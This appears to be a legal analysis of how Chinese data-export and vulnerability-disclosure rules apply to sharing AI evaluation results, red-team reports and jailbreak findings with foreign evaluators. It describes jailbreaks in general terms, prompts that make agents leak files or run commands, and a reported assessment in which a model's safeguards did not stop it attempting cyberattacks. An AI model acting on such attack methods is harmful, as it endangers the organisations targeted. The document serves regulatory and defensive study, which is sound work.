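The first three limits add up to 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, not counting public holidays. The CAC can extend the review if the case is complicated or the application needs more material. It must tell the developer the expected length of the extension, but the measures set no maximum. An AI red-team report could easily count as complicated, since the CAC would have to bring in other ministries and specialised bodies, and none of them has published a standard for judging such reports.

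The outcome of a re-examination is final, but the measures do not prevent a company from filing a new application for a smaller set of data.

Under the 2022 measures, an approval lasted two years, and the developer had to apply for a new assessment at least 60 working days before it expired. The 2024 Provisions, in Hao's translation, extended the period to three years and let the developer apply for a three-year extension. They also appear to require the developer to apply during the last 60 working days rather than before them. Applying at the start of those 60 days would be wise, because the Provisions do not specify whether exports may continue if the approval expires before the CAC responds.

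The developer also needs a new assessment before the approval expires if the purpose, scope or type of data changes in a way that affects security, if the evaluator wants to keep the data for longer, or if either company comes under new control. Relevant changes in the law or security environment of the evaluator's country require one too. AI testing makes changes in the data likely. If the application described red-team reports on one version of a model, a report on the next version might fall outside the approval, so the developer should describe the category broadly enough to cover later versions.

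### How the criteria apply to a foreign evaluator

Article 8 of the measures lists what the CAC weighs, starting with purpose and necessity. The measures do not mention safety testing, whether as a good or a bad reason for an export. The CAC has explained necessity only for personal information. SESEC's *Part 2—Q&A on China’s Data Export Security Management Policies*, a translation of the April 2025 answers, reports that the CAC looks at whether the export needs to happen, how many people it involves and which items of data it includes.

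If reviewers asked similar questions about a red-team report, the developer would have to explain why the evaluator could not work from a summary or visit Shanghai. The developer could say that the evaluator needs 50 of the 2,000 attack transcripts to confirm that they were marked correctly, and that nobody can check the marks without reading the model's answers. Saying only that the evaluator wants to check the developer's work would be a weak answer.

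The CAC also weighs the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. A red-team report is small, but its sensitivity counts against approval because a single page may be enough to repeat an attack. The developer could improve its chances by fixing the weakness before applying, since a prompt that no longer works on any model in use is much less dangerous.

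The CAC also considers the recipient country's data protection policies and laws and its cybersecurity environment. The measures contain no list of approved countries. If a British authority could legally compel the evaluator to hand over the transcripts, the CAC could count that against the export, whatever the evaluator promised and however careful it was.

The evaluator's own data protection must also meet the requirements of Chinese law and mandatory national standards. It does not have to meet recommended standards such as GB/T 43697-2024. It is unclear how a London company would satisfy rules written for systems in China, such as the level 3 security rating for systems that process important data. The company would probably have to show that its controls were equivalent.

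The contract is the part that the developer and evaluator can do most about. Under Article 9 it must cover at least the following, and several of these points conflict with how evaluators normally work:

| What the contract must cover | Difficulty for an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Purpose, method and scope of the data's use | The evaluator may want to reuse the prompts to test other companies' models |
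| Place and length of storage, and what happens to the data afterwards | Others can check a published result only if the evaluator keeps the evidence |
| Limits on passing the data to anyone else | Publishing a finding passes it to everyone |
| Security measures if control of the evaluator, or its country's laws, change | A buyer or a new government may not want the same restrictions |
| Remedies, liability and disputes | A small non-profit may be unable to pay for a serious leak |
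| Emergency response if someone leaks or misuses the data | The evaluator may have to warn the developer before it warns the public |

An ordinary confidentiality agreement does not replace the duties on data exports, as the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2026) points out about company takeovers in *从资本出境到能力出境*. The firm also advises companies to limit a foreign party's remote access to what that party needs and to review the access regularly. For the evaluator, that would mean a login that opens only the approved transcripts.

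The application would be harder if the recipient were a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The measures do not exclude governments, but a government institute may share its findings with security agencies, and the CAC is unlikely to trust those agencies with a description of how to attack Chinese banks. The measures also require a contract or another document "with legal effect", so a non-binding memorandum of understanding between two institutes would not be enough.

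King & Wood Mallesons notes that sending documents to a foreign regulator can itself be a data export, and that the foreign country's rules do not override Chinese law. So a legal duty to give the institute test results would not excuse the developer from the assessment. The separate ban on giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement bodies without approval should not apply to an institute that only tests models, but it might apply if the institute could also investigate and punish companies.

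The remaining criteria cover data security, people's rights over their personal information, the exporter's compliance with Chinese law, and anything else the CAC thinks it should assess. Past exports without a required approval could count against the developer.

### What the published results show

The CAC's April 2025 answers contain the only known breakdown of results for important data. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, of which 44 involved important data. Seven of the 44 (15.9%) failed. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC cleared 325 of them (63.9%).

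One percentage is a share of applications and the other is a share of data items. The CAC probably approved some applications only in part. Otherwise, the seven failed applications would have contained all 184 rejected items, an average of 26 each, compared with an average of about nine items in the successful applications. A developer should therefore list its score table, attack prompts, model answers and system prompt as separate items, so that the CAC can refuse one without refusing the rest.

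Failures were less common among applications in general. The CAC approved more than 90% of data exports in 2024, according to Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*. Most projects that failed did so because the company had not obtained people's consent. A few failed because the exporter had not shown enough need to send important data abroad, or because of security risks. A red-team report without personal information would not need consent, so necessity and security would be the main obstacles.

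The 15.9% failure rate comes from only 44 applications, too few to predict how an AI application would fare. Even if the 44 were a random sample of similar applications, the long-run failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. They are not a random sample, because companies with hopeless cases may never have applied. The CAC also did not publish the sectors, so it is unknown whether any of the 44 involved an AI developer. The figures do show that the CAC sometimes approves exports of important data.

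The CAC averaged fewer than ten completed assessments a month between September 2022 and March 2025, and only about three every two months involved important data. The pace had slowed by the end of that period, with the total rising by just 13 between the end of 2024 and March 2025, according to MLex's *China unveils important data security review pass rates in policy update* (2025). The 2024 Provisions probably caused much of the slowdown by raising the thresholds for personal information, so that fewer companies had to apply.

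Later official statements have added little. The CAC marked the second anniversary of the Provisions in March 2026 with a statement about easier data flows and lower costs for companies, but GMT8 Press' *Implementation of the Regulations on Promoting and Standardizing the Cross-border Flow* (2026) gives no totals. In August 2026 the People's Daily reported in *让数据跨境流动又快又好* that Shanghai accounted for about 40% of all completed assessments, but it did not give the national number. The Shanghai office has therefore had more practice than most at preparing applications.

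### Urgent warnings

An eleven-week wait may be acceptable for a planned evaluation, but it is too long for an urgent warning. Suppose the red team finds a prompt that makes the developer's model reveal customers' payment details, and a bank in Frankfurt uses the same model. The bank needs to know within hours. If the finding is designated important data, the developer could file a complete application that afternoon and the CAC could still take more than two months to decide without missing its deadlines.

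The emergency exemption in the 2024 Provisions would not cover an attack prompt designated as important data. Article 5 exempts exports of personal information when they are really necessary in an emergency to protect a person's life, health or property. Protecting the bank's customers may well count as protecting property, but the article states that the personal information it exempts "does not include important data".

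The legal scholar Liu Jinrui (2024) explains this limit in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* by arguing that exemptions of this kind remove only the checks that protect individuals' rights. On that view, an emergency can justify risking one patient's privacy, but the state still wants to review a risk to national security.

Neither the measures nor the Provisions create a fast route for important data. The 45 working days are a maximum, so the CAC could approve an urgent application in a day. But the developer has no right to ask for priority, and the only power the measures give the CAC over the timetable is to extend it. The closest thing to a fast route is the car guidelines' exemption, as MIIT reads it, for fixing reported vulnerabilities and incidents, but no such rule exists for AI in general.

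One way the developer can prepare is to write a warning that leaves out the designated material. For example, it could tell the bank to switch off the model's access to payment records without explaining how the attack works. The bank could act on that immediately, but it could not check the claim or look for similar flaws.

Alternatively, the developer could apply in advance for permission to send a defined category of vulnerability reports to named recipients. An approval lasts three years and can cover repeated exports, so it might include findings made after it was granted. But the CAC would have to judge the sensitivity of flaws nobody has discovered, so it might agree only to a narrow category, such as flaws the developer has already fixed in China.

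### Penalties and known cases

The measures contain no fines of their own and leave punishment to the three main laws. For important data, the relevant provision is Article 46 of the Data Security Law:

| | Ordinary breach | Serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Warning and possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, with possible suspension of business or loss of licences |
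| Managers and staff directly responsible | Possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan |

The top fine of 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, is small for a leading AI company, and losing a licence would matter far more. If the file also contains personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. The users' details in an unlawfully exported incident log could therefore lead to a larger fine than its national security content.

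The Cybersecurity Law amendments in force since January 2026 removed that law's fine for critical infrastructure operators that unlawfully send data abroad, and refer those cases to the other laws. They did not change the fines in the Data Security Law. According to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), the amendments also provide for lighter penalties, or none, and allow the authorities to freeze the assets of foreign organisations and individuals that harm China's network security.

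That last power could in principle be used against the evaluator. The Network Data Security Management Regulations also provide for legal liability when someone processes data abroad in a way that harms China's national security or public interest. Receiving a report would hardly be enough to create liability, but publishing a working attack on Chinese banks might be.

If an export that the CAC has already approved no longer meets the security requirements, the CAC can order the developer to stop, fix the problem and apply again. Anyone, including a competitor or a former employee, may report an unlawful export to the authorities.

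There appears to be no public record of a penalty for exporting important data without an assessment. The best-known export case concerns personal information. In September 2025 Chinese police announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' details to its head office in France without using any of the three procedures. In January 2026 the CAC's Shanghai office published eight model cases on network data security, which Mondaq interprets as a sign that regulators are still focused on privacy and cybersecurity.

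A more serious risk is criminal liability, as a railway case from before the 2022 measures suggests. Chinese state media reported in April 2022 that a Shanghai company had collected radio signals along railway lines for a foreign client and given the client remote access to them. The authorities classified the data as intelligence and arrested people on suspicion of illegally supplying it to a foreign party. They used criminal law, which applies whether or not a ministry has listed the data as important. The exemption for undesignated data would therefore be no defence to such a charge. An ordinary evaluation result is very different from railway signals, but a log entry containing part of a power company's network diagram is more similar.

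## Evaluation results

The Shanghai developer's evaluation results range from a single percentage to step-by-step instructions for an attack, even though they look like the least sensitive of its files. No national department appears to have designated any of these results as important data, but a ministry could do so later. Developers in Beijing already have a local list to consider.

An evaluation result has up to five layers, and a developer can send one without the others. The grades below are predictions, since no authority has ruled on any of the layers.

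| Layer | What an outsider learns | Likely grade under Annex G |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Nothing new | General |
| Unpublished scores | How strong a model is before its developer announces it | Usually general; research comparisons from a leading laboratory may be important |
| Question bank with the model's answers | What the developer tests for and where the model fails | Usually general; doubtful if the answers contain harmful material |
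| Full transcripts | Everything the model wrote, sometimes including its reasoning | Depends on the subject |
| Technical settings | How to repeat the test, and sometimes how the developer built the model | General for test settings; design details may be important |

Published scores are the easiest results to classify, and Chinese institutions release them too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reports in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the language models it tested gave false information in more than 10% of outputs, and that models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. The institute does not name the models.

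### The tests that Chinese rules call for

Many evaluation results exist because of GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the safety of generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and it supports their filings with regulators. Like GB/T 43697, it is a recommended standard. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts.

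The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or split the country, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and wrong or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An appendix describes three banks of test questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
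|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

For the first bank, people check one sample by hand and software checks another, and both samples must reach 90%. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks about core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The developer must update all three banks at least once a month.

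The overall result can be as short as three percentages, from which a foreign evaluator would learn little except that the model passed. The full record would reveal more. The pass mark is 90%, so a model could pass with prohibited material in 200 of its 2,000 answers, and the record would include each of those answers with its question. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so the record may also contain text that a filter would hide from ordinary users.

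The standard neither requires the question banks to be kept secret nor restricts their export. It recommends that developers store "safety annotation data" separately, but that data consists of labelled examples for training.

### Political questions and mathematics scores

A mathematics score could affect national security only through what it reveals about China's technological strength, but a bank of politically sensitive questions could also affect political security. In CISTEC's translation, GB/T 43697's list of national security considerations begins with the security of the state's political power, political system, ideology, and ethnic and religious policies, and it also includes socialist core values. Harm to any of these interests counts as harm to national security, which has the lowest threshold for important data. An official could argue that the bank gives a hostile foreign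 broadcaster both the questions that make a Chinese model attack the Communist Party and the answers.

This argument may be too broad. GB/T 43697 gives a direct effect on political security as its example of the "particularly serious" harm to national security that makes data core data, the highest tier. If officials applied the argument literally, a routine compliance file could become core data. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this for a file that every public chatbot company is supposed to update monthly.

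Chinese researchers have also published similar material. *M3-SafetyBench*, a paper by Yang, Cheng and colleagues in a Chinese scientific journal, describes a bank of more than 170,000 items and announces its release. The bank includes 1,340 questions on ideology, 1,543 on the Party and government, and 12,586 attack prompts on ideology. The paper also gives political safety scores for 19 named models, ranging from 69 to 97 out of 100. If political questions and scores were important data by their nature, releasing them would have needed the CAC's approval. However, the paper notes that earlier researchers rarely covered or published questions on ideology, so publishing them is not yet an established practice.

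Foreign institutes can write their own political questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) did so when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier CAISI test on politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as US models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

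A foreign institute cannot obtain the developer's own marking rules this way. Under GB/T 45654, developers should set out procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks, and these show how a company interprets the official limits on speech. If a regulator supplied some of the criteria in confidence, the developer should remove them and ask the regulator before exporting the rest. A political question bank without such material is probably general data, but this is less certain than for a mathematics score.

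### Unpublished capability results

Suppose a leading Chinese laboratory has finished a model but not announced it, and internal tests show a large improvement in mathematics. One argument for treating the results as important data is that factor f of Annex G covers scientific strength and competitiveness. The argument is stronger because the list of national security considerations in CISTEC's translation includes scientific strength, core technologies and international technological competitiveness. A regulator could therefore treat a loss of competitiveness as harm to national security, not just to the economy, and apply the lower threshold.

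The 2025 export list for Jiangsu's free trade zone sets a precedent in another field by treating undisclosed drug production data as important if they reflect frontier biotechnology research. The drug data need not involve export-controlled technology, because that has a separate entry. A regulator could easily write a similar entry for undisclosed AI test results.

Foreign governments would be interested in the results. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the leading American ones. If that gap closed, the US government could learn of it from an unpublished score before the laboratory was ready to announce it.

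The best counterargument is that a score shows what a model can do but not how the laboratory achieved it. A rival cannot build a better model just by knowing that someone else's scored 92%. Anyone can test the model once it goes on sale, so a leak may only reveal the score a few weeks early. The harm from a leak falls on one organisation, so it would not normally make the score important data.

The trade-secret wording in factor o can also support the view that evaluation results are not important data. The logistics chapter of the Beijing government's list has a similar entry for unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of key companies. Its examples are cargo volumes at major transport hubs, an industry's total trade and plans for emergency reserves. These all concern an industry or important infrastructure, whereas a benchmark score describes one company's product. The Jiangsu entry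 supports the opposite view, since it could cover data on a single company's drug.

The argument that scores are not important data is much weaker for research comparisons than for the final score of a finished model. Before training a large model, a laboratory may train dozens of small ones to compare different mixtures of data or training methods. A table of those results shows which choices worked, and a rival could use it to skip months of failed experiments. Among unpublished scores, a table of this kind from a leading laboratory is the most likely to be important data, so the laboratory should ask its regulator before sending it abroad.

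### Transcripts and technical settings

Transcripts need to be classified by content. A model's solutions to 5,000 school mathematics problems contain nothing that could harm the public. A rival could train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, but it could get similar answers by paying for the service. Reasoning that customers never see would be more valuable to a rival.

Settings vary in the same way. An evaluator needs to know how much randomness the developer allowed, how long the answers could be and which tools the model could use. Researchers routinely publish such details. For example, Yang and colleagues give the randomness setting they used for all 19 models. These settings describe the test and reveal almost nothing about how the developer built the model.

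A settings file may also contain design details, such as the mixture of training data, the rules for rewarding good answers or parts of the source code. Unpublished design details from a competitive model closely match the wide reading of factor f, and losing them could do far more damage than losing a score, so the developer should keep test settings and design details in separate files.

### Dangerous capabilities

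Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks need separate treatment, because Annex G has factors on both subjects. A score on either subject may contain nothing usable. For example, knowing that a model answered 70% of virology questions correctly does not help anyone grow a virus. At most, a would-be attacker could use the score to choose which model to try. Several steps lie between the score and any harm, so it is difficult to call the harm direct.

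*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a score can reveal without supplying an attack. The two government institutes published it in July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

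The transcript of that one successful attempt would be far more sensitive, because it would show the commands in order. Some of them might fail against a real company's network, since the simulated one was weakly defended and had a deliberate way in. A biology transcript could contain a working laboratory method, and factor n, on biological weapons, could apply even if that method were already public. A regulator would probably consider a transcript with correct, usable instructions for a weapon to be important data, so the absence of a catalogue would not be a safe reason to send it abroad.

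A test's name does not reliably indicate what its transcripts contain. A biology test may produce 500 refusals and 20 useless answers, while a general chemistry test may produce one dangerous answer. An expert has to read the transcripts, or at least those the markers scored as successful.

In rare cases the score itself could be sensitive. If an unreleased Chinese model could break into well-defended networks that no public model could enter, the result would reveal a capability of interest to foreign armed forces. A regulator could invoke factor f, on scientific strength, or factor q, on AI security. The developer should ask the regulator before sending that result abroad, even if it is a single number.

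### What publication changes

Once a developer has lawfully published data, the data no longer match factor h, which covers undisclosed attack methods, or the example of unpublished statistics in factor o. Factors f, n and q do not mention disclosure, but publication still affects the grade because leaking a file that anyone can already download usually does little further harm.

Two entries in the Beijing government's logistics chapter show how a list can treat published data. One excludes management data that listed companies disclose in their annual reports. The other covers actual customs clearance times unless Chinese customs has officially published them, so leaked times would remain on the list. If an AI catalogue used the second approach, a developer could not treat its evaluation results as public merely because a former employee had posted them online.

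The developer also cannot avoid the export rules by publishing a file first. Posting it on a website in China lets people abroad view and download it, which fits the CAC's description of an export. Uploading it to a foreign code-sharing site or submitting it to a conference in Vienna sends it abroad. If the file is important data that needs an assessment, the developer must get approval before publishing it.

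### What aggregation removes

A pass rate based on 1,000 answers doesn't reveal what the model wrote in each one. It reveals more when the groups are small and the recipient has the questions. GB/T 45654 allows as few as 20 questions for some risks. If the developer tests all 20 and reports a 95% pass rate, the model failed exactly one, and an evaluator with the question bank and access to the model could probably find it in a few minutes. Combining the 31 risks into five or six larger groups would make the failure harder to find.

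Combining data across companies can make it more sensitive. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate the eight-month gap. It used a method from school exam analysis that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The probability that a model completes a task depends on the difference between the two scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on ability, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

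Each benchmark result concerned one model, but together the results gave an estimate of China's position in AI. CAISI's estimate covered publicly released models. A Chinese institute with unpublished scores from every leading laboratory could produce a much more revealing estimate, so it would have a stronger reason than any single laboratory to ask for approval before sending the combined scores abroad.

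### Testing a Chinese model abroad

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows how a foreign institute can obtain every layer of a result without anyone exporting it from China. DeepSeek had released the weights, so anyone could download them and run the model. In April 2026 CAISI ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia chips, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test, then used nine benchmarks, including two non-public ones.

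DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test but only 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was level with American models that were only two months old.

If the servers were outside mainland China, the answers and scores all originated abroad. CAISI decided why and how to produce them, nobody sent them from China, and nobody abroad accessed data stored there. DeepSeek therefore had nothing to file with the CAC, even though the results were less favorable than its own. Any question about exporting the model itself would have arisen earlier, when DeepSeek released the weights.

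This weakens the case for restricting routine scores of downloadable models, since a foreign institute can produce them itself. CAISI does so regularly. NIST, its parent agency and the US standards body, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But an institute cannot reproduce a laboratory's unpublished training experiments or run a model whose weights remain secret.

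How the rules apply is less clear when a model is tested before its weights are available. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and their assessment does not give the servers' location. If the servers were in China, the model's answers came from China, and the uncertainty about remote tests applies.

The car guidelines, in Geopolitechs' translation, exempt data that a company receives from abroad, processes in China and sends out again, if the company adds no important data or personal information from China. No similar guidelines exist for AI, but Article 37 of the Regulations applies only to data from operations in China, so DeepSeek could correct an error in CAISI's score table and send it back. If DeepSeek added a column of its own unpublished results, it would have to assess separately whether that column was important data.

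### A Beijing developer's three files

Suppose a developer registered in Beijing sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret. It wants to send an evaluator in London a 40-row score table, a bank of 2,000 questions with the model's answers, and raw transcripts with the system settings. None of the files contains personal information.

The score table has 31 pass rates, one for each risk in GB/T 45654, and nine capability scores on public benchmarks. The developer can send it abroad. Anyone with an account can run the capability tests, and a poor pass rate would mainly embarrass the developer. The table should therefore fall outside the competitiveness entry in Beijing's list, even if "test data" in that entry includes results. Before sending the table, the developer should combine any very small groups of questions and remove scores for unreleased models.

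The failed answers in the question bank need to be assessed separately from the rest. If the model passed on 93% of 2,000 questions, 140 answers contain prohibited material. Some of these could match the content entry in Beijing's list, which covers text that could do harm if leaked. The developer could reply that the chapter containing this entry covers only training data, but that argument fails if the developer has trained a model on the bank, as GB/T 45654 suggests doing.

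The other 1,860 answers and their questions are probably general data and can leave China, if someone has checked them for confidential criteria and for dangerous answers that the markers missed. The developer should keep the 140 failures in Beijing until the district authority confirms in writing that they fall outside the list. In the meantime, it can tell the evaluator how many failures there were in each risk group. If the developer has never trained on the bank, it has a good argument that the whole file can leave under Article 2, but it would still be worth waiting for written confirmation before sending the failures.

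The developer should not send the third file as it stands. Its settings include the training data mixture and the source code of a component that controls the model's tools. Beijing's competitiveness entry lists algorithm source code, and relying on the disputed narrow reading would be risky when the file contains some of the developer's most valuable information. The developer needs either a security assessment or written confirmation that the list does not cover the file. It must also check the export control lists.

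Removing the design details and sending the rest in stages would be quicker. Once someone has checked the transcripts on ordinary subjects, they can go with the test settings. Any transcript with a working cyberattack or biological method should stay in Beijing unless the CAC approves its export. The evaluator can still check most of the scores, because repeating a test requires the randomness setting and the length limit but not the model's design details.

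## Red-team findings and unpublished vulnerabilities

A red-team report matches the wording of Annex G more closely than any evaluation result does, because factor h lists undisclosed attack methods and undisclosed major vulnerabilities. No national department appears to have designated such reports as important data, so the exemption in Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions still covers them. Separate rules from 2021 are a more immediate obstacle for the Shanghai developer, because they restrict who may receive unpublished vulnerabilities regardless of the data's grade.

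### What factor h requires

To match factor h, a finding must also be usable in a cyberattack on a key target. CISTEC's translation mentions supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through a product or supplier they rely on, and social engineering, which tricks people into giving access.

"Undisclosed" is hard to apply to prompts because many attacks on models are unpublished variations on published techniques, such as asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A sensible test is whether a competent attacker could work out the prompt from published material. If so, leaking the report would add little to what attackers can already do. A flaw reported in confidence to a ministry or a software maker remains undisclosed, since the public cannot read about it.

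The standard's list of national security considerations suggests what "major" means. It includes data that someone could use to cause a major incident through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or core technical equipment. On that reading, a vulnerability is major if exploiting it could cause a major incident. That depends on who uses the product as well as on how bad the flaw is, so a technical severity rating measures only part of it. In November 2026, researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities reported 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect data against future computers and rated 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). A critical flaw might still not be major under factor h if it were in a program with 40 users.

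Factor e, on physical security, also uses the term "key target", and its examples include important manufacturers, railways and oil pipelines. Factor h's examples include the customer lists of government and defence bodies. A bank's payment system or a power grid would probably count as a key target, but a florist's chatbot would not.

A prompt that makes a chatbot write a rude poem therefore falls outside factor h, even if it is secret. A prompt that makes a power company's maintenance assistant reveal the company's network diagram fits factor h much better. A flaw in software that thousands of organisations use may also fit, even if the red team never tested it on a key target, because some of those organisations are likely to be key targets.

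### The 2021 vulnerability rules

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products" in July 2021, and they took effect that September. In *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021) set out the duties by role and explain that network products include hardware and software. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list the rules as part of China's cybersecurity law.

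| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of the product | Verify and fix the flaw; report it to MIIT within two days; notify the maker of any flawed component; tell users about the risk and the fix |
| Operator of a network | Verify and fix flaws in its own systems |
| Anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws | Prevent leaks; wait for a fix before publishing; keep unpublished flaws from foreign parties other than the provider |

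The two-day reporting period starts when the provider finds the flaw or learns of it. Others who find a flaw do not have to report it to MIIT, though the rules encourage them to. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the two-day duty as controversial because it gives state authorities the details of the flaw.

This duty affects foreign evaluators too. If the London evaluator privately tells the Shanghai developer about a flaw in its product, the developer must report it to MIIT within two days. An evaluator that objects should settle the matter before testing starts, although a confidentiality agreement would not remove the developer's legal duty to report.

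### The bar on foreign recipients

The rules prohibit finders from giving "undisclosed information about security vulnerabilities in network products" to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The quoted wording is Duan and Xie's English version, and Han Kun's Chinese table matches it. Neither version sets a minimum severity or mentions important data. Information about an unpublished flaw in a photo-editing app could therefore be general data and still be covered by the prohibition.

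Even if the CAC's security assessment allowed the data to leave China, the 2021 rules would still restrict who may receive the vulnerability details. Duan and Xie list no procedure for getting permission to share a flaw with another foreign party. The restriction would also apply if the evaluator read the report in Shanghai, because the evaluator would still be an overseas organisation.

The restriction applies until the information becomes public, even if the company has already fixed the flaw. Finders normally may not publish before the provider offers a fix, and when they do publish, they must include the fix or another precaution. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which arrange their own assessment before publication. This is the closest the rules come to providing for urgent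 warnings, but it covers publication, not a private message to one foreign customer.

It is less clear whether the bar covers a provider's flaws in its own product. Han Kun's tables list the bar among the rules for people and organisations that find, collect or publish flaws. A developer with a red team finds flaws, so it could be both a provider and a finder. But a provider also has to tell users about risks and fixes, and some users are abroad. If the bar applied fully to providers, a Chinese router maker might violate it by giving foreign users this required information. The developer therefore has a reasonable argument that it may share flaws in its own model with people abroad. The argument is weaker for sharing with the London evaluator than with a foreign customer, because the evaluator does not need the details to protect itself.

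A developer cannot make this argument about someone else's product, and neither can a researcher. For example, a Chinese member of a joint team who found an unpublished flaw in a third company's encryption software could tell that company, but could not send the details to a colleague in Helsinki first.

Han Kun's 2021 tables list fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for finders who refuse to correct a breach or whose breach is serious. The authorities could also suspend the business or revoke its licences.

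### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model give answers its developer has tried to prevent. Factor h can cover a jailbreak even if it doesn't count as a vulnerability, because the factor also covers attack methods. Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability matters more under the 2021 rules, which apply only to security vulnerabilities.

One argument for including jailbreaks is that "network products" is a broad term. A model that a company sells or runs online is at least part of a software product, and a jailbreak defeats one of that product's protections. Officials also use the word "vulnerability" for AI products. In April 2026 one of China's national vulnerability databases issued a bulletin reporting a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Trivium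 China links the bulletin to worries about OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer. But OpenClaw can have ordinary software bugs, so the bulletin is weak evidence that officials count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026) reproduces an official Japanese definition of AI safety that refers to vulnerabilities of AI systems as well as attacks from outside. The definition shows that it is natural to speak of vulnerabilities in AI systems, but it has no authority in China.

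The 2021 rules are designed for cases where a provider can verify a flaw, repair it and send users an update, which is a reason not to apply them to every prompt that produces a prohibited answer. Developers can block a particular prompt, but they often cannot stop every rewording of it. GB/T 45654 also lets a model pass with some prohibited answers. If every prompt that produced one of these answers revealed a vulnerability, a single test could require a compliant developer to file 200 reports in two days, which the ministries are unlikely to have wanted.

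A better approach is to classify a prompt by what it achieves. A prompt that makes a model write an insult or a false statement produces bad content but does not breach security. If a prompt makes an AI agent run a stranger's commands or reveal another customer's files, the result is the same as that of a conventional security flaw, so the prompt should count as a vulnerability even though the attacker typed ordinary sentences. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a planned Chinese benchmark that addresses both data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Under this approach, the 2021 rules would cover a prompt that causes a leak but normally not one that causes a hallucination.

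Under this approach, it is unclear whether a prompt that extracts working attack code from a chatbot counts as a vulnerability in the chatbot, because the prompt does not break into the chatbot's own systems. If the code exploits an unpublished flaw in someone else's product, the 2021 rules would cover it. Factor h could also apply to the code.

The answer also affects shared databases of jailbreaks. Under MIIT's 2022 measures on vulnerability platforms, anyone running a public website that collects flaws in other organisations' products must register it with the ministry. Platforms used only to repair the owner's products and systems are exempt. A developer's own page for reporting jailbreaks should therefore need no registration, but a public database covering ten companies' models might.

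### Attack tools and the technology export list

Red teams often use software to write and test attacks, and an evaluator may ask for that software along with the results. Sending it abroad could raise questions under China's technology export rules as well as its data rules. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). The consultation closed on 15 November.

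Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. An automated red-teaming program might fall under either category, depending on what it produces, though one that only rewrites rude questions probably falls under neither.

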